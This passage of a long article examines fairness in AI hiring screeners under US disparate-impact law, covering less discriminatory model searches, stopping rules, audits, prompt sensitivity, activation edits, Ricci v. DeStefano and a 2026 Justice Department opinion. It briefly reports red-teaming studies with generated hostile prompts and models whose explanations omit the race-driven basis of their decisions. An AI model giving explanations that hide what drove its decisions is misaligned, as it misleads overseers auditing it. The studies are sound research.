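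The method also requires someone to decide which variables are qualifications. Yu and colleagues classified education as a business necessity for all five of their jobs. That classification would have counted the effect of Duke Power's diploma rule as justified, the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Griggs*. The researchers acknowledge that their classification is a normative choice and that others are possible. At the warehouse, the gap between men and women could look justified or not depending on whether an unbroken career counts as a qualification.

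One option is to use the job posting to define which qualifications are relevant. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, did this with 186 postings, treating the required and preferred qualifications as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. They generated pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time, and many other models did worse. When two candidates were equally qualified, models often picked one instead of declaring a tie, and in some occupations they favoured Black or female candidates.

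These models are from 2025 or earlier, but the test is still useful because an employer whose screener failed it would struggle to argue business necessity. Passing shows only that the screener follows the posting, and the posting may itself include requirements unrelated to the job. Duke Power's would presumably have asked for a diploma, which the Supreme Court held in Griggs had not been shown to be related to job performance.

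In a lawsuit, the employer proposes what is relevant and has to convince the court. The most persuasive $U$ would therefore measure job performance, such as how well recommended candidates perform as supervisors after a year, but the employer can observe this only for people it hired. Agreement with past recruiters is much easier to measure, but a floor on agreement limits how far the model can correct the recruiters' mistakes.

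### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Accuracy counts a model's mistakes but does not say who bears them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants in group A would do the job well, and 240 of 1,000 in group B. Two models each make 200 mistakes:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: wrongly recommended / wrongly rejected | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 |
| Group A: total recommended | 320 | 280 |
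| Group B: wrongly recommended / wrongly rejected | 40 / 60 | 60 / 40 |
| Group B: total recommended | 220 | 260 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Gap | 10 points | 2 points |

Both models recommend 540 people, but X has an adverse-impact ratio of 0.69 and Y has a ratio of 0.93. Researchers call this model multiplicity. It arises partly because training involves chance, such as in the order of the training examples. An employer that trained X could have gotten Y with a different random seed, the number that sets those chance choices.

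Relying on chance to find a fairer model is a bad strategy, though. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, studied every possible set of decisions whose accuracy is within a stated tolerance of the best. They found that a random choice among these was much less fair than the result of a deliberate search. A larger tolerance quickly adds more models to choose from, but with enough data the average model loses all the accuracy that the tolerance allows, so an employer that allows a two-point loss should expect to lose about two points. These results overstate what is possible in practice, because they include decisions that no ordinary training method would produce.

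The room for choice shrinks as a model approaches perfection. A perfect model would recommend 300 people from group A and 240 from group B, a gap of six points. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out where the conflict begins. They define usefulness as the true positive rate minus $\lambda$ times the false positive rate, where $\lambda$ sets how much a wrong recommendation matters. If group 1 has the higher base rate, an equally useful model with no gap exists whenever the current model's usefulness is at most

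$$U^* = 1 - \min\!\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\, \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](b_1 - b_2).$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the base rates. In the example, with $\lambda = 1$, recommending 60 unqualified people from group B closes the perfect model's gap with the smallest loss in score. They are 4.1% of the 1,460 unqualified applicants, so $U^*$ is 0.959. Models X and Y both score about 0.75, far below the threshold.

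When base rates differ, accuracy and equal selection rates conflict only for extremely accurate models, so an employer cannot defend a gap merely by citing that conflict. But Laufer and colleagues prove that a less discriminatory model exists by selecting people according to their known outcomes, which no real screener can do, and they caution that training may not find such a model.

They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. But an employer with complete information about the applicants can efficiently get as close as it likes to the minimum level of discrimination. If the law counts only meaningful improvements as alternatives, this computational difficulty is a weak excuse for not finding one.

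### Judging an alternative on past data

Suppose a rejected applicant's expert builds a model and claims that it is as accurate as the employer's and has a smaller gap between groups. Checking accuracy and checking the gap require different data. Before deployment, the employer has examples with known outcomes. After deployment, it knows who applied and whom the model recommended, but it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

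Laufer and colleagues show that an expert can use the data to construct a rule that only appears to be a less discriminatory alternative. If no two applicants are identical, some rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap in selection rates between groups on the new data. For example, it could select only the people who turned out well in the old data, and everyone in the new data. No court would accept this rule as an alternative, but a flexible neural network can memorise its data in much the same way, so there is no clear boundary between such a rule and a real model. Engineers normally catch memorisation by testing on data they kept back, but in court the expert may already have seen all the data.

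Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm as one "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original with a significantly smaller disparity. If both models are of the same type, measurements on representative data can support the projection. If the employer used a simple formula and an expert proposes a very large neural network instead, the court must also consider whether the network would work on new applicants.

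A harder case arises when an employer chooses between two models with identical results before deployment, and a year of applications then shows that the other model would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues suggest using only the earlier data to judge whether the employer did something wrong, and all the data to decide what it should do next. They leave open how a court should resolve the tension. Title VII's wording may help, since it refers to an employer that *refuses* to adopt an alternative. The employer could not have refused the other model before anyone could see its advantage, but it could do so after a plaintiff showed it the new results.

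Laufer and colleagues retrained conventional classifiers, chose whichever of up to 100 versions had the smallest gap on one set of data, and tested it on another. On census income data, this reduced the gap by about 4.5 points for decision trees, by 1.7 points for logistic regression, and by one point or less for random forests. The random forests also became slightly more useful, but logistic regression became somewhat less useful. On a small German credit dataset, where the initial gap was tiny, the search produced no significant improvement.

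The chosen version was often not the best on the new data. With random forests on the census data, it was best only 30% to 37% of the time. Even a careful employer will therefore reject some models that later turn out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues argue against punishing an employer just for having considered and rejected such models.

### When a search has gone far enough

Critics object that there is always another model to try. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a financial-services blogger who complained that nobody had proposed any limits on the search. Official guidance has been inconsistent about cost. HUD said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some added cost does not by itself rule out an alternative.

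Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. The employer sets an accuracy floor, trains models one at a time by the same randomised procedure, and discards any that miss the floor. Let $Y_t$ be the smallest gap among the first $t$ acceptable models. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chance that the next model will beat the best one so far never exceeds

$$\bar p_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

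at any point after the first model. A new model can improve the gap by at most $Y_t$, since that would bring it to zero. The expected gain from training one more model is therefore at most $Y_t\,\bar p_t$, and the employer stops when this falls below a threshold $\gamma$.

Suppose the best gap so far is 5 points, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the employer will stop once another run would reduce the gap by less than half a point on average. This requires $\bar p_t$ to fall below 0.1, which happens at the 70th model. The employer can then state with 95% confidence that the expected reduction is below half a point. The bound holds however often the employer checks it, so the employer doesn't need to fix the number of runs beforehand. With a threshold of a twentieth of a point, the search would take 985 models.

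This makes the objection much weaker. The rule always stops eventually, and it produces a record that others can check. The employer still has to choose $\gamma$, which is the cost of a run divided by the value of reducing the gap by one point. If a run costs $200, a threshold of half a point values a one-point reduction at $400. One point is ten interviews for every thousand women who apply. The employer might be reluctant to defend that price, but a court could see it and evaluate it.

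The guarantee covers only the procedure the employer chose. If the training data contain the recruiters' prejudices, the employer may correctly conclude from the rule that more seeds will not help, even though better data would. The guarantee also assumes that each run is an independent draw, but engineers usually use what they learn from one run to plan the next. Because the employer measures gaps on a limited number of applicants, the proof also requires that the part of the best measured gap due to luck not shrink as the search continues.

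Hays and colleagues tested the rule with three types of classifier on three datasets about income, employment and mortgages. The largest and smallest gaps often differed by about 20 points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, training another narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. The rule generally continued for tens of models longer than necessary, and sometimes more. Each model cost about $0.00004 to train, so the employer would have little basis for objecting to the expense. Fine-tuning a language model costs far more, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on larger datasets to vary less.

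### What a claimant with little computing power can show

A plaintiff usually has to prove that a less discriminatory model exists, but may have neither the data nor the computers that a developer can use to search for one. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the plaintiff train small models and extrapolate from them to the defendant's model.

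The plaintiff trains several models with different penalties on the gap and plots each one's prediction error (its loss) against its gap. The lower edge of these points is the frontier, the lowest loss available at each gap. Cen and colleagues derive a formula that approximates it:

$$\text{loss}(\Delta) = C_1 + C_2\left(N^{-C_3} + D^{-C_4}\right) + s(\Delta).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap, $N$ is the number of model parameters and $D$ is the number of training examples. The curve $s$ has three more constants. A larger model or more data lowers the whole frontier without changing its shape, so the plaintiff can estimate the constants from small models and insert the defendant's $N$ and $D$. If the defendant's model has a nine-point gap and the curve reaches the same loss at a four-point gap, that is evidence of an alternative with a smaller gap.

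The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and the defendant's values of $N$ and $D$. Whether a court would order the defendant to provide them is a separate question. Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough. But the formula has seven constants, so fitting it to seven models leaves no data to check the fit. In their own experiment they used 100 penalty weights with three runs for each.

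Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on artificial data, with 10,000 examples of 20 numbers each, and varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. The predicted curves matched the measured frontiers well but imperfectly, and several sets of constants fitted about equally well. They call the method conservative because better training could always reveal a lower frontier. That is true of the small models the plaintiff trained, but a curve extrapolated from them can be too low as well as too high. A defendant's expert would ask why the plaintiff chose one set of constants over another.

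*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The test assumes that none exists and checks whether a finite sample provides enough evidence to reject that assumption, which suits a rule that puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff. Its definition of an alternative is strict because the new model must be at least as accurate for each group separately.

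If the warehouse employer tuned a model with public weights, the plaintiff may not need to extrapolate. An expert with a sample of the résumés could download the same base model and repeat the tuning. The scaling method is more useful against a vendor that built its own large model.

### Searching among fine-tuned models

When fine-tuning, the employer can easily vary the seed, the mix of training examples, the size or placement of the adapter, the prompt, or the limit in the group constraint. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) combines the usual search within one family of models with a search across families. For the warehouse, searching across families would mean trying different base models. Shortlisting tests by Seshadri and colleagues give this some support, because different suppliers' models favoured different groups.

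Most of the evidence that retraining changes group disparities comes from small classifiers, and the clearest evidence from a fine-tuned language model concerns speech. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) tuned a transcription model with six different random seeds, starting from the same weights each time. The six versions' error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like the training data. On a separate set of recordings, their error rates for Black speakers differed by 4.68 points. In a balanced comparison, the seed explained 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and how much the model compressed the audio explained 8.3%.

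An employer that tested only overall accuracy on familiar data would not have noticed this. However, compression affected the age and gender gaps more than the seed did, and the seed's influence fell sharply when Ginjala and colleagues roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied. Transcription errors also differ from selection rates.

*Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to allocative decisions, using language models tuned on a few examples from tables of credit, income and medical data. Models with similar accuracy gave opposite answers for some people, sometimes even when a model was confident. This shows that individual outcomes depend on chance, but the study did not measure whether gaps between groups do too. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found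 moderate differences across three random seeds, but in cognitive biases rather than in the treatment of groups.

An employer can also change how a model reaches decisions without retraining it. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) had a small Llama model reason through each case 32 times. A second model scored each attempt's reasoning for fairness, and the attempts it scored as fairer counted more toward the final answer. Compared with a majority vote, this reduced gaps in error rates between groups on all three tasks tested, and accuracy sometimes rose. However, the model has to work through every case 32 times.

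For the warehouse, varying the limit is probably the best place to start, because it changes the gap on purpose instead of waiting for luck. The employer could tune one model with a limit of 9 points and others with limits of 6, 3 and 1, discard those below the usefulness floor, and keep the one with the smallest measured gap. This solves the floor problem with the constrained training it already has. It could then try more seeds and prompts around that model. If it draws the prompts at random from a fixed pool, it can also use the stopping rule. (Whether it may lawfully choose a model for its effect on racial groups is a question for disparate-treatment law.)

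The last step is to measure the selected model's gap again on applicants who were not used in the search. Suppose 70 models all have a true gap of 5 points, and the employer tests each on a new sample of 1,000 applicants per group. The smallest measured gap will typically be close to zero by chance. Testing every model on the same applicants reduces this effect but does not remove it.

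## Whether the constraint still holds in use

Suppose the employer's chosen screener meets the limit when tested on applicants the employer kept out of both training and the search. That result covers only the prompt, settings and cutoff used in the test, and the employer may well change all three within a year.

### New text in the prompt

During training, the program puts each résumé in a particular prompt. Recruiters later add a job description, a paragraph about company values or a request to be choosy.

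Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how much such additions matter. They changed the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from IT workers to signal Black or white men or women. They then asked language models whether to interview each applicant, always including one of four instructions against bias. The instructions seemed to work with a bare prompt. Next, they added job locations and text about company culture from Meta's careers page.

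The table shows how many percentage points more often each model recommended the Black versions than the white ones, averaged over the four instructions. A minus sign means the model favoured the white versions.

| Model | Bare prompt | With company detail | With company detail and an internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
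| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

With one of the instructions, Mistral recommended 44% of the Black versions of otherwise identical résumés and 30% of the white versions, an adverse-impact ratio of 0.67. When company detail produced gaps between men and women, they were smaller and generally favoured women.

The size of these gaps changed unpredictably with the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by about 8 points when it answered yes or no. Asking it for a sentence or two of reasoning first reduced the gap to almost nothing, and telling it to accept only the top 10% brought the gap back to 7 points. Karvonen and Marks found no explanations that mentioned race or sex, so reading them would not have revealed the bias. They looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent group, and found no mention of this in its reasoning.

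These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have a similar problem. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice for Indian users, found that a fairness instruction usually reduced bias but increased it in some models, including GLM 5.1. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues found no prompt-based method that worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

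None of these studies tested a trained constraint, which is much stronger than an instruction. But training limits the gap only on the prompts it uses, so a constraint trained with one prompt could fail in the same way on other prompts. The employer should vary the company descriptions and job postings during training, and keep some back for the final test.

### Editing the model's internal signals

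The last column of the table shows an alternative to instructions. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged these over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction $u$ associated with race. While the model runs, the program replaces each activation $v$ with

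$$v' = v - \big(\langle v,u\rangle - b\big)\,u,$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the activation's position along that direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups average 4 and 2, then $b$ is 3, and the program moves an activation at 4.5 to 3 without changing anything at right angles to $u$. They did the same for sex.

The directions came from artificial scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés in which only a college affiliation signalled race. Mistral had favoured applicants affiliated with Howard or Morehouse over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory by 7.6 points. After the edit, it favoured the Georgetown or Emory applicants by about 1 point. The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

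The averages somewhat overstate how well the edit worked. With one of the four instructions, the edited Gemma-3 12B still recommended women 5.4 percentage points more often than men. The way the edit closed the racial gap also differed across models. Mistral's rate for Black applicants fell from 46% to 33%, while its rate for white applicants barely changed. Gemma-3 12B's rates for both groups rose to 67%.

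A bigger limitation is that the edit targets the model's response to race, but the adverse-impact ratio also depends on everything else in the résumé. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 real applications before any model saw them. The lowest ratio between racial groups still ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 across nine language models. Some of that may reflect qualifications, but an employer that had promised a ratio of at least 0.8 would have missed it with eight of the nine models.

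### Test methods, conversations and settings

Besides their experiment on résumé summaries, Zollo and colleagues ran three studies of how test conditions affect a fairness result. One was on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They had seven language models each write 1,000 hostile question templates, inserted "women" as the target, and put the questions to four chatbots. They counted an attack as successful if a toxicity classifier scored any sentence of the reply at 0.2 or more. Llama-3-8B looked like the least safe chatbot across all seven attacking models, but a developer who used only Mistral-7B to write the attacks would have ranked Llama-3-8B the safest.

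In the next study, hostile questions about gay people followed zero, one, three or five exchanges about school mathematics or medicine. Gemma-2-9B looked less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when the question came first, but more discriminatory when it came after other exchanges. The comparison is flawed because Gemma-2-9B wrote the earlier replies for both models, so only Gemma-2-2B was continuing another model's text. The reversal is still a reason to test a lender's chatbot in the middle of a conversation.

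The last study varied guidance scale, a setting in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 that controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Zollo and colleagues generated 128 images of women from each of four ethnic groups and scored them with a classifier for sexual content. At a setting of 3, the groups' scores were similar. At 7 and above, images of Latina women scored far higher than the rest. The classifier may be biased, but that would not easily explain why the gap appeared only at higher settings.

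Language models have a comparable setting, temperature, which controls how random their answers are. For a one-word answer, a temperature of $t$ raises the odds of "yes" to the power $1/t$. In the earlier model that gave every man a 55% chance of "yes" and every woman 45%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the chances to 60% and 40%. The ratio of women's chances to men's falls from 0.82 to 0.67, and at a temperature of 0.2 it is 0.37. An engineer who lowers the temperature to make the screener more consistent would break the four-fifths rule without changing the model's weights.

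### Models that act

An agent is a model that takes steps itself, such as rejecting an application or requesting a document. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure discrimination in agents' actions in *AgentFairBench*. They wrote artificial profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, and presented each profile under six names suggesting white, Black or Hispanic men or women. Four models made 7,909 decisions across conditions in which a model decided directly, reasoned first, staged a debate with itself or could ask for more information.

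The study's most useful result corrects a statistical mistake in an early draft. A model's score for the same profile varies from run to run. The draft compared the spread of scores across six names with the difference between two identical runs, and presented the ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity. But if the noise follows a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the gap between two, so nearly all of the apparent disparity was noise.

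With the correction, names had a consistent effect in 4 of 34 combinations of model, domain and condition. All four were in hiring, and profiles with white men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of the four, Anthropic's Sonnet also failed the four-fifths rule, advancing 50% of the white men and 65% of the Black women, a ratio of 0.77. That figure comes from only 24 profiles. In two other combinations, scores varied unusually widely, but no group consistently did better.

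The lending and triage tests detected no effect. They would have detected a large effect about nine times in ten, but a moderate one only about half the time. Morla and colleagues had predicted that more elaborate deliberation would amplify disparities, but they saw no such pattern and had too little data to rule it out. They also couldn't determine whether models require extra information from some groups more often.

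Despite the benchmark's name, every decision was a single model call without tools, so the experiment cannot show how disparities build up over several steps. Suppose an agent screens résumés, emails a follow-up question and books interviews, and group B gets through each step at 0.9 times group A's rate. Each step passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.73, which fails it. A constraint on the screening step alone would not prevent this.

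### Fewer interviews and uneven overrides

The warehouse screener might give each applicant a score from 1 to 5, with 1,000 applicants in each group:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 200 | 190 |
| 3 or lower | 700 | 750 |

If everyone who scores 4 or 5 is interviewed, 300 people from group A and 250 from group B are interviewed, a ratio of 0.83. Interviewing only those who score 5 lowers the ratio to 0.60.

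Asking the model to be selective can do the same. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, the ratio between GPT-4o's acceptance rates for white and Black applicants under one instruction fell from 0.96 to 0.50 when the prompt asked for only the top 10%. The 0.50 figure is imprecise because GPT-4o accepted only 14 of 222 white versions and 28 of 222 Black ones. Under the other three instructions, the ratio stayed between 0.80 and 0.90.

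Published ratios often come from a low cutoff. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring-software firm Eightfold, counted anyone at or above the median score as selected. Llama 4 Maverick selected 54% of Black applicants and 66% of Asian applicants, a ratio of 0.81. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that selected only the top 10% of Asian applicants would lower the ratio to about 0.54. The same calculation lowers the worst racial ratio for Eightfold's own model only from 0.96 to about 0.87. The company was testing its own product, but a small gap in scores does leave more room to raise the cutoff.

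The employer can prepare for this by imposing the constraint at every cutoff it might use:

$$0.8\,q_A(c) - q_B(c) \le 0 \quad \text{for each cutoff } c.$$

The strictest cutoffs are the hardest to enforce because they leave the fewest selected applicants to measure.

Managers can undo the constraint as well. Let $q$ be the share of a group that the model recommends, $k$ the share of those recommendations that managers accept, and $r$ the share of the other applicants whom managers interview anyway. The group's interview rate is

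$$qk + (1-q)\,r.$$

Suppose the model recommends 30% of group A and 25% of group B. Managers accept 90% of the recommendations from group A and 80% of those from group B. They also interview 5% of the group A candidates the model didn't recommend, and 2% of those from group B. The interview rates are then 30.5% and 21.5%, so the ratio between the groups falls from 0.83 for the model's recommendations to 0.70 for interviews. The employer could tune the model to recommend 29% of group B to compensate, but that correction would be wrong as soon as the managers changed. It would do better to find out why they override the model unevenly.

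### Further fine-tuning

A vendor may deliver a constrained model that the employer then tunes again on its own documents. Even harmless documents can change how a model treats groups of people. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tuned four small models on about 1,000 questions and answers on subjects such as animal breeding, where selecting by sex is normal. They also asked the models about fairness between men and women. A grading model classified between 0.6% and 3.4% of the answers as seriously objectionable before tuning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

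The same tuned models gave objectionable answers less than 4% of the time on each of three general safety tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the damage. In a parallel experiment on privacy, mixing in general safety examples did not reliably prevent the damage, even when they outnumbered the tuning examples four to one, but mixing in examples from the affected subject did. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

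In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary tuning. They tuned four open models on common conversation datasets, producing 235 versions, and tested them on the BBQ stereotype questions. Small adapters generally disturbed fairness less than methods that learn an artificial prefix for the prompt. Overall averages often hid declines in fairness for particular categories, such as nationality and sexual orientation.

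Fixing a bias later can also cause harm. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four correction methods to ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, often made another worse. An employer that corrects a gap between men and women should therefore measure the racial gap again.

None of these experiments started with a model trained under a group constraint or measured selection rates, so it is unknown how long such a constraint would last. Penalizing drift from the starting model might help. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) observes that a strong penalty can hinder debiasing by keeping a model close to its biased starting point, and the same penalty might keep a constrained model close to the limit it was trained to meet. Keeping the constraint itself in the objective during every later round of tuning would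 be safer, but the employer would need group labels, which the vendor may have used without passing them on.

### What a vendor can promise

If the weights are frozen, a vendor can guarantee that an internal edit to the model itself along a single direction puts every applicant at the same position on that direction, whatever the prompt, because this follows from the edit's formula. But the guarantee covers only the model's internal signals, and the model may carry information about race in other ways. The vendor can also report that this version of the model met a limit on a described set of applicants, with a stated prompt, temperature and cutoff. A training certificate such as FARO's would at best support a similarly conditional claim, about data resembling the model's training data.

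The adverse-impact ratio in actual hiring depends not only on the model but also on who applies, what recruiters add to the prompt, how many people the employer interviews and which recommendations managers ignore. The vendor controls few of these, so only the employer can promise a ratio for its interviews, and it has to keep measuring that ratio to know whether it has kept the promise. A contract could have the vendor guarantee the model's ratio over a stated range of prompts and cutoffs, and have the employer retest whenever it leaves that range or tunes the model again. If the vendor guarantees a ratio of 0.83 at a cutoff of 4 and the employer interviews only applicants who score 5, the guarantee is still true, but the employer's own ratio is 0.60.

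## When correcting a disparity is itself discrimination

A man rejected by the warehouse's constrained screener could also sue. In the earlier example, the Lagrangian method added 0.6 to the reward for recommending anyone from group B and subtracted 0.48 for anyone from group A. If group A is men, he can argue that the employer marked him down because of his sex. He would face the same legal standard as a woman, because the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that courts may not demand more of plaintiffs from majority groups.

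The employer would answer that it was trying to avoid a disparate impact on women. Whether that is a defence depends mostly on Ricci v. DeStefano, a case about firefighters.

### New Haven's promotion exams

*Ricci v. DeStefano*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 2009, concerned exams that 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took in 2003 for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consultant $100,000 to design the exams. The consultant rode along with officers to learn what the jobs involved, and oversampled minority firefighters in this research so that the exams would not favour white candidates.

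White candidates passed the lieutenant exam at a rate of 58.1%, compared with 31.6% for Black candidates and 20% for Hispanic candidates, so the adverse-impact ratios were 0.54 and 0.34. City rules limited each promotion to the top scorers, and all ten candidates eligible for the eight open lieutenant posts were white. Both sides threatened to sue, and the city threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have been promoted then sued.

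The Court held, five to four, that the city had violated the ban on disparate treatment. The city's goal was to avoid disparate-impact liability, but the majority reasoned that it had still rejected the results because the highest scorers were white.

The firefighters wanted a rule that an employer may never take race-based action to avoid a disparate impact or, failing that, may do so only if it is actually breaking the law. The majority thought the first rule ignored the statute's ban on disparate impact and the second would bring voluntary compliance "to a near standstill". The city wanted good faith to be enough, which the majority thought would lead to quotas in practice. The majority settled on a standard in between, which requires the employer to have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it didn't act.

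A large disparity alone does not meet that standard. New Haven would have been liable only if the exams were not job-related, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity, and it had little evidence of either. Likewise, the warehouse employer could not justify a sex-based correction by pointing to a nine-point gap. It would need evidence that its model penalizes something irrelevant to the job, such as breaks in employment, or that an equally useful model has a smaller disparity.

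The majority added that if the city certified the results and then faced a disparate-impact suit, the threat of a disparate-treatment suit would protect it. But in 2011 a federal appeals court still let Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, sue New Haven over the weight it had given the written exam.

### Adjusting scores

Title VII also contains a more specific ban, in 42 U.S.C. § 2000e–2(l). Even with good motives, an employer may not adjust applicants' scores on an employment-related test, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added the ban in 1991, in the same law that wrote disparate impact into the statute, to stop "race-norming", the practice of ranking each applicant only against others of the same race.

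A screener that applied separate cutoffs to men and women, as Narla's tool did to income bands, would violate this provision if the screener counts as an employment-related test. The provision does not define that term, but a model that scores applicants from 1 to 5 looks enough like a test that an employer should assume the ban applies.

*Ricci* shows that a rule can violate the ban even if it treats all scores alike. New Haven argued that it could have rounded scores to whole numbers and treated equal scores as ties, making four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that adopting this method after seeing the results, to make minority scores look higher, would have been an unlawful adjustment.

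Training a model before anyone applies is different, since there are no scores to adjust yet. The rejected man's lawyer would say the employer made the adjustment in advance.

### Admissions, voting and the attack on disparate impact

Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority in *Ricci* but argued in a separate opinion that if the government may not discriminate by race, it may not require employers to do so either. He said disparate-impact law often pushes employers to make decisions because of racial outcomes, and he predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection". He thought disparate-impact law might survive as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, but doubted that Title VII's provisions were narrow enough for that.

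Two later rulings strengthened his position. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It also criticised broad racial categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" as arbitrary. An employer with a group constraint on race would probably use those categories.

The second ruling, *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), concerned voting. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district after lower courts found that its earlier map probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had amended in 1982 to cover discriminatory results. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Section 2 imposes liability only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The earlier map was lawful under that test, so the state had no compelling reason to rely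 on race when it drew the new one, as JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026) explains.

Six weeks later, the Justice Department applied the same reasoning to employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that nearly every hiring criterion disadvantages some group, so employers who fear liability will watch their racial numbers and adjust their hiring. To avoid this, the Office would treat a disparity only as evidence that an employer likely intended to discriminate. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reads the opinion as a request that the Supreme Court "update" *Griggs* as *Callais* updated the voting cases.

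The opinion would change each step of a disparate-impact case. The plaintiff would have to prove, from the first filing onward, that the specific practice caused the disparity. The employer would need to show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. An alternative would have to work just as well at no greater cost, and if that were reasonably debatable, the employer would win. If the warehouse used a screener with 82% accuracy and a nine-point gap, and a plaintiff offered one with 81.5% accuracy and a five-point gap, the plaintiff would probably lose on the Office's view.

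The concern about incentives is real, since New Haven did what the Office describes, but the legal argument is weaker. The opinion lists high school graduation requirements among the practices that courts should presume to be job-related, yet the Supreme Court struck down such a requirement in *Griggs* without proof of discriminatory intent. The Office replies that the facts in *Griggs* at least suggested intent, which is true, but the justices did not rely on it. The presumption is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 amendment, which requires the employer to prove business necessity.

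*Callais* is an imperfect precedent too. The justices reasoned partly that Congress enacted Section 2 to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids only intentional discrimination in voting. As applied to private employers, Title VII rests on Congress's power over interstate commerce, which has no such limit. But the argument that government may not push employers into using race still applies to Title VII.

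For a private employer facing a Title VII suit today, the authorities carry different weight:

| Authority | Weight in court |
|---|---|
| Title VII, including the 1991 amendments | Binding |
| *Griggs* and the *Ricci* majority | Binding |
| *Students for Fair Admissions* and *Callais* | Binding on admissions and voting; persuasive on employment |
| Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci* | Not binding |
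| The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion | Not binding on courts |

The EEOC, however, has to follow the opinion, which treats even a neutral practice as intentional discrimination if the employer adopted it to change the racial balance. An employer with a group constraint may therefore face more risk from the agency than one with a disparity it has never examined. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises employers to review any policy that uses race or sex in employment decisions.

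### Whether a group constraint is a preference

Legal scholars were divided on this question well before *Callais*. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) argues that courts will probably see most fairness methods as affirmative action. It compares these methods to the University of Michigan's old admissions system, which gave underrepresented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale. The Supreme Court struck down that system in 2003. The reward adjustments in the Lagrangian method look a lot like those points.

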